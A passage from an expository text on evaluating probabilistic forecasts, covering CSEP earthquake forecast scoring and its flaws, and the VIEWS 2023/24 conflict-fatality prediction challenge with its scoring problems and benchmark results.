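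The full distributions scored higher than the Poisson version in every period, with the largest gains in years with major earthquakes. In 1999 and 2010, the full version outscored a uniform Poisson forecast by about 4.5 and 5.2 nats per earthquake, while the Poisson version did much less well. A simpler model, based on smoothed maps of past earthquakes, matched or slightly beat the Poisson version in some one-year tests, including those for 2000, 2001 and 2014, but it never beat the full version.

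Even with five million simulations, some possible counts never occurred in a given cell. This is the weakness of the counting estimator, and Nandan and colleagues had to smooth the distributions to avoid infinite scores. The simulated catalogues contained dependence between cells, but they added up the cells' scores as if the cells were independent. Their result therefore shows the value of better distributions for single cells, not the value of modelling dependence.

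CSEP now also accepts simulated catalogues as forecasts. *A combining earthquake forecasting model between deep learning and Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence* (2023) lists four tests for them, which check the number of earthquakes, their magnitudes, their locations and a *pseudo-likelihood*. The number test asks how often the simulated catalogues contain at least as many earthquakes as occurred, and how often at most as many. The pseudo-likelihood, given in *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), is with the sign changed

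$$\bar N-\sum_{j}\ln\hat\lambda(k_j),$$

where $\bar N$ is the average number of earthquakes per simulated catalogue and $\hat\lambda(k_j)$ is the average rate in the cell of the $j$-th observed earthquake. The evaluator computes the same quantity for every simulated catalogue and checks whether the observed value would be unusual among them.

Clustering affects this test only through the comparison with simulated catalogues. Two forecasts with the same average rates get the same observed value, however differently they describe aftershocks. The one with more clustering has a wider range of simulated values, so it passes more easily. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) points out that these tests check whether a forecast is consistent with the data and do not compare forecasts. It also warns that the older Poisson tests can reject a forecast whose expected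 counts are perfectly correct. Dependence between cells therefore affects whether a catalogue forecast passes, but does not improve its rank.

### One-day and multi-year earthquake forecasts

CSEP applies the Poisson score to periods of very different lengths. A five-year forecast covers a period that starts at once, and it is scored on all the earthquakes in that period, so it doesn't have a long horizon in the sense used for disease. Forecasters can't update it after a large earthquake, so the score compares the whole aftershock sequence with expected numbers that they fixed years earlier.

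One-day forecasts can change every day. On the day after a large earthquake, an ETAS model raises the expected counts in all the surrounding cells. By the chain rule, the sum of the daily scores is the score of the whole record, so a model scores better if it describes how one day's earthquakes affect the next day's. The score still treats earthquakes in different cells on the same day as independent, which matters most on the day of a large earthquake, when many aftershocks follow within hours. The sum of the daily scores is a poor guide to which model would forecast the next five years best, for the same reason that a good path score doesn't guarantee a good eight-week forecast.

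For the long forecasts, evaluators also test whether the score is plausible under the model. They simulate counts from the forecast, score them, and reject the forecast if the real data score unusually badly by comparison. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) explains a flaw in this likelihood test. If a forecast predicts too many earthquakes, its simulations score badly, because more earthquakes usually mean a worse total score. The real data then look unusually good, and the test never rejects a forecast for that. Evaluators can fix this by comparing the observed score only with simulations that have the observed number of earthquakes.

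### Deaths in armed conflict

VIEWS, the Violence Early Warning System, forecasts armed conflict and has held two competitions. The first was on changes in the number of deaths, and a forecast of no change beat most of the models. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which required full distributions of the number of deaths. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that helped to run it, counted 23 models from 13 teams.

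Teams forecast monthly deaths in conflicts that involve a state, either for every country in the world, for map cells about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. For the live test, they used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, at horizons of 3 to 14 months. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. About 87% of the monthly counts for countries and 99% of those for map cells are zero.

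Each forecast consisted of 15 to 1,000 simulated values for one place and month. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, and a logarithmic score, called the *ignorance score*, was secondary. The organisers rejected the ordinary form of the logarithmic score because it would regularly have given infinite penalties. They adjusted every forecast to 1,000 values and sorted these into 11 bins, from zero deaths to more than 1,000. They then added one extra value to each bin, so the lowest possible probability was 1/1011 and the largest possible penalty was 6.9 nats.

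The extra values make the score improper. Hegre and colleagues blame the bins, but a logarithmic score for bins is proper, though it ignores how a forecast spreads probability within a bin. The extra values pull every forecast slightly towards equal probabilities, so a team does best by exaggerating. A team that believes there is a 95% chance of no deaths gets its best expected score by reporting 95.9%. Teams can mix a broad distribution into their own forecasts, as suggested earlier, without creating this incentive.

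The way they expanded forecasts with fewer than 1,000 values to that number is a more serious flaw. In their example, a team submits the values 0, 0, 0, 2, 11 and 4, and 10 deaths occur. None of the six values is in the bin for 6 to 10 deaths, yet the procedure gives that bin a probability of 18%. The software function they used, which is meant for signals such as sound, draws a smooth wave through the values in the order given, and the wave passes through the range from 6 to 10 on its way up to 11 and down again. Reordering the same six values would therefore change the score. Teams that submitted 1,000 values avoided the problem.

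Published results for simple benchmark forecasts show how much the choice of score matters. They are averages for countries from 2018 to 2023, with the ignorance score converted from bits to nats.

| Benchmark | Ranked probability score (deaths) | Ignorance score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.10 |
| Same as the latest month | 158.2 | 0.79 |
| The country's own past 12 months | 49.4 | 0.45 |
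| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 0.79 |

Forecasts drawn from the country's own past 12 months are the best by both measures. Repeating the latest month ties for second by the ignorance score but is by far the worst by the ranked probability score, because of a single year. In 2023 its ranked probability score was 679, while the forecast of no deaths scored 54, the average number of deaths per country and month. An error that large must come from forecasting far too many deaths, since this benchmark repeated the toll of October 2022 in every month of 2023. Without that year, it would have scored 54.0 and beaten the forecast of no deaths, at 57.5.

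These averages combine all the months in each year, so they can't show whether the ranking changes between 3 and 14 months ahead. The entries would make an interesting test of this because they include both iterated and direct forecasts. One team made iterated forecasts by moving each country through a series of conflict states month by month. Another made direct forecasts, choosing how much past data to use separately for each country and horizon. The organisers planned a full evaluation after the live test ended in June 2025. During the test, they updated the ranking on their website as the death counts came in, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024).

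VIEWS did not score dependence between countries, map cells or months, because its three scores treat each place and month separately. A team that foresaw a war spreading across a border would have scored no better than a team that gave the same probabilities for each country but treated the countries as independent. The submission format numbered every simulated value, so if value 17 for Sudan and value 17 for Chad had come from the same simulated future, the organisers could have scored both countries together with the energy score. But the rules did not require teams to link the values.
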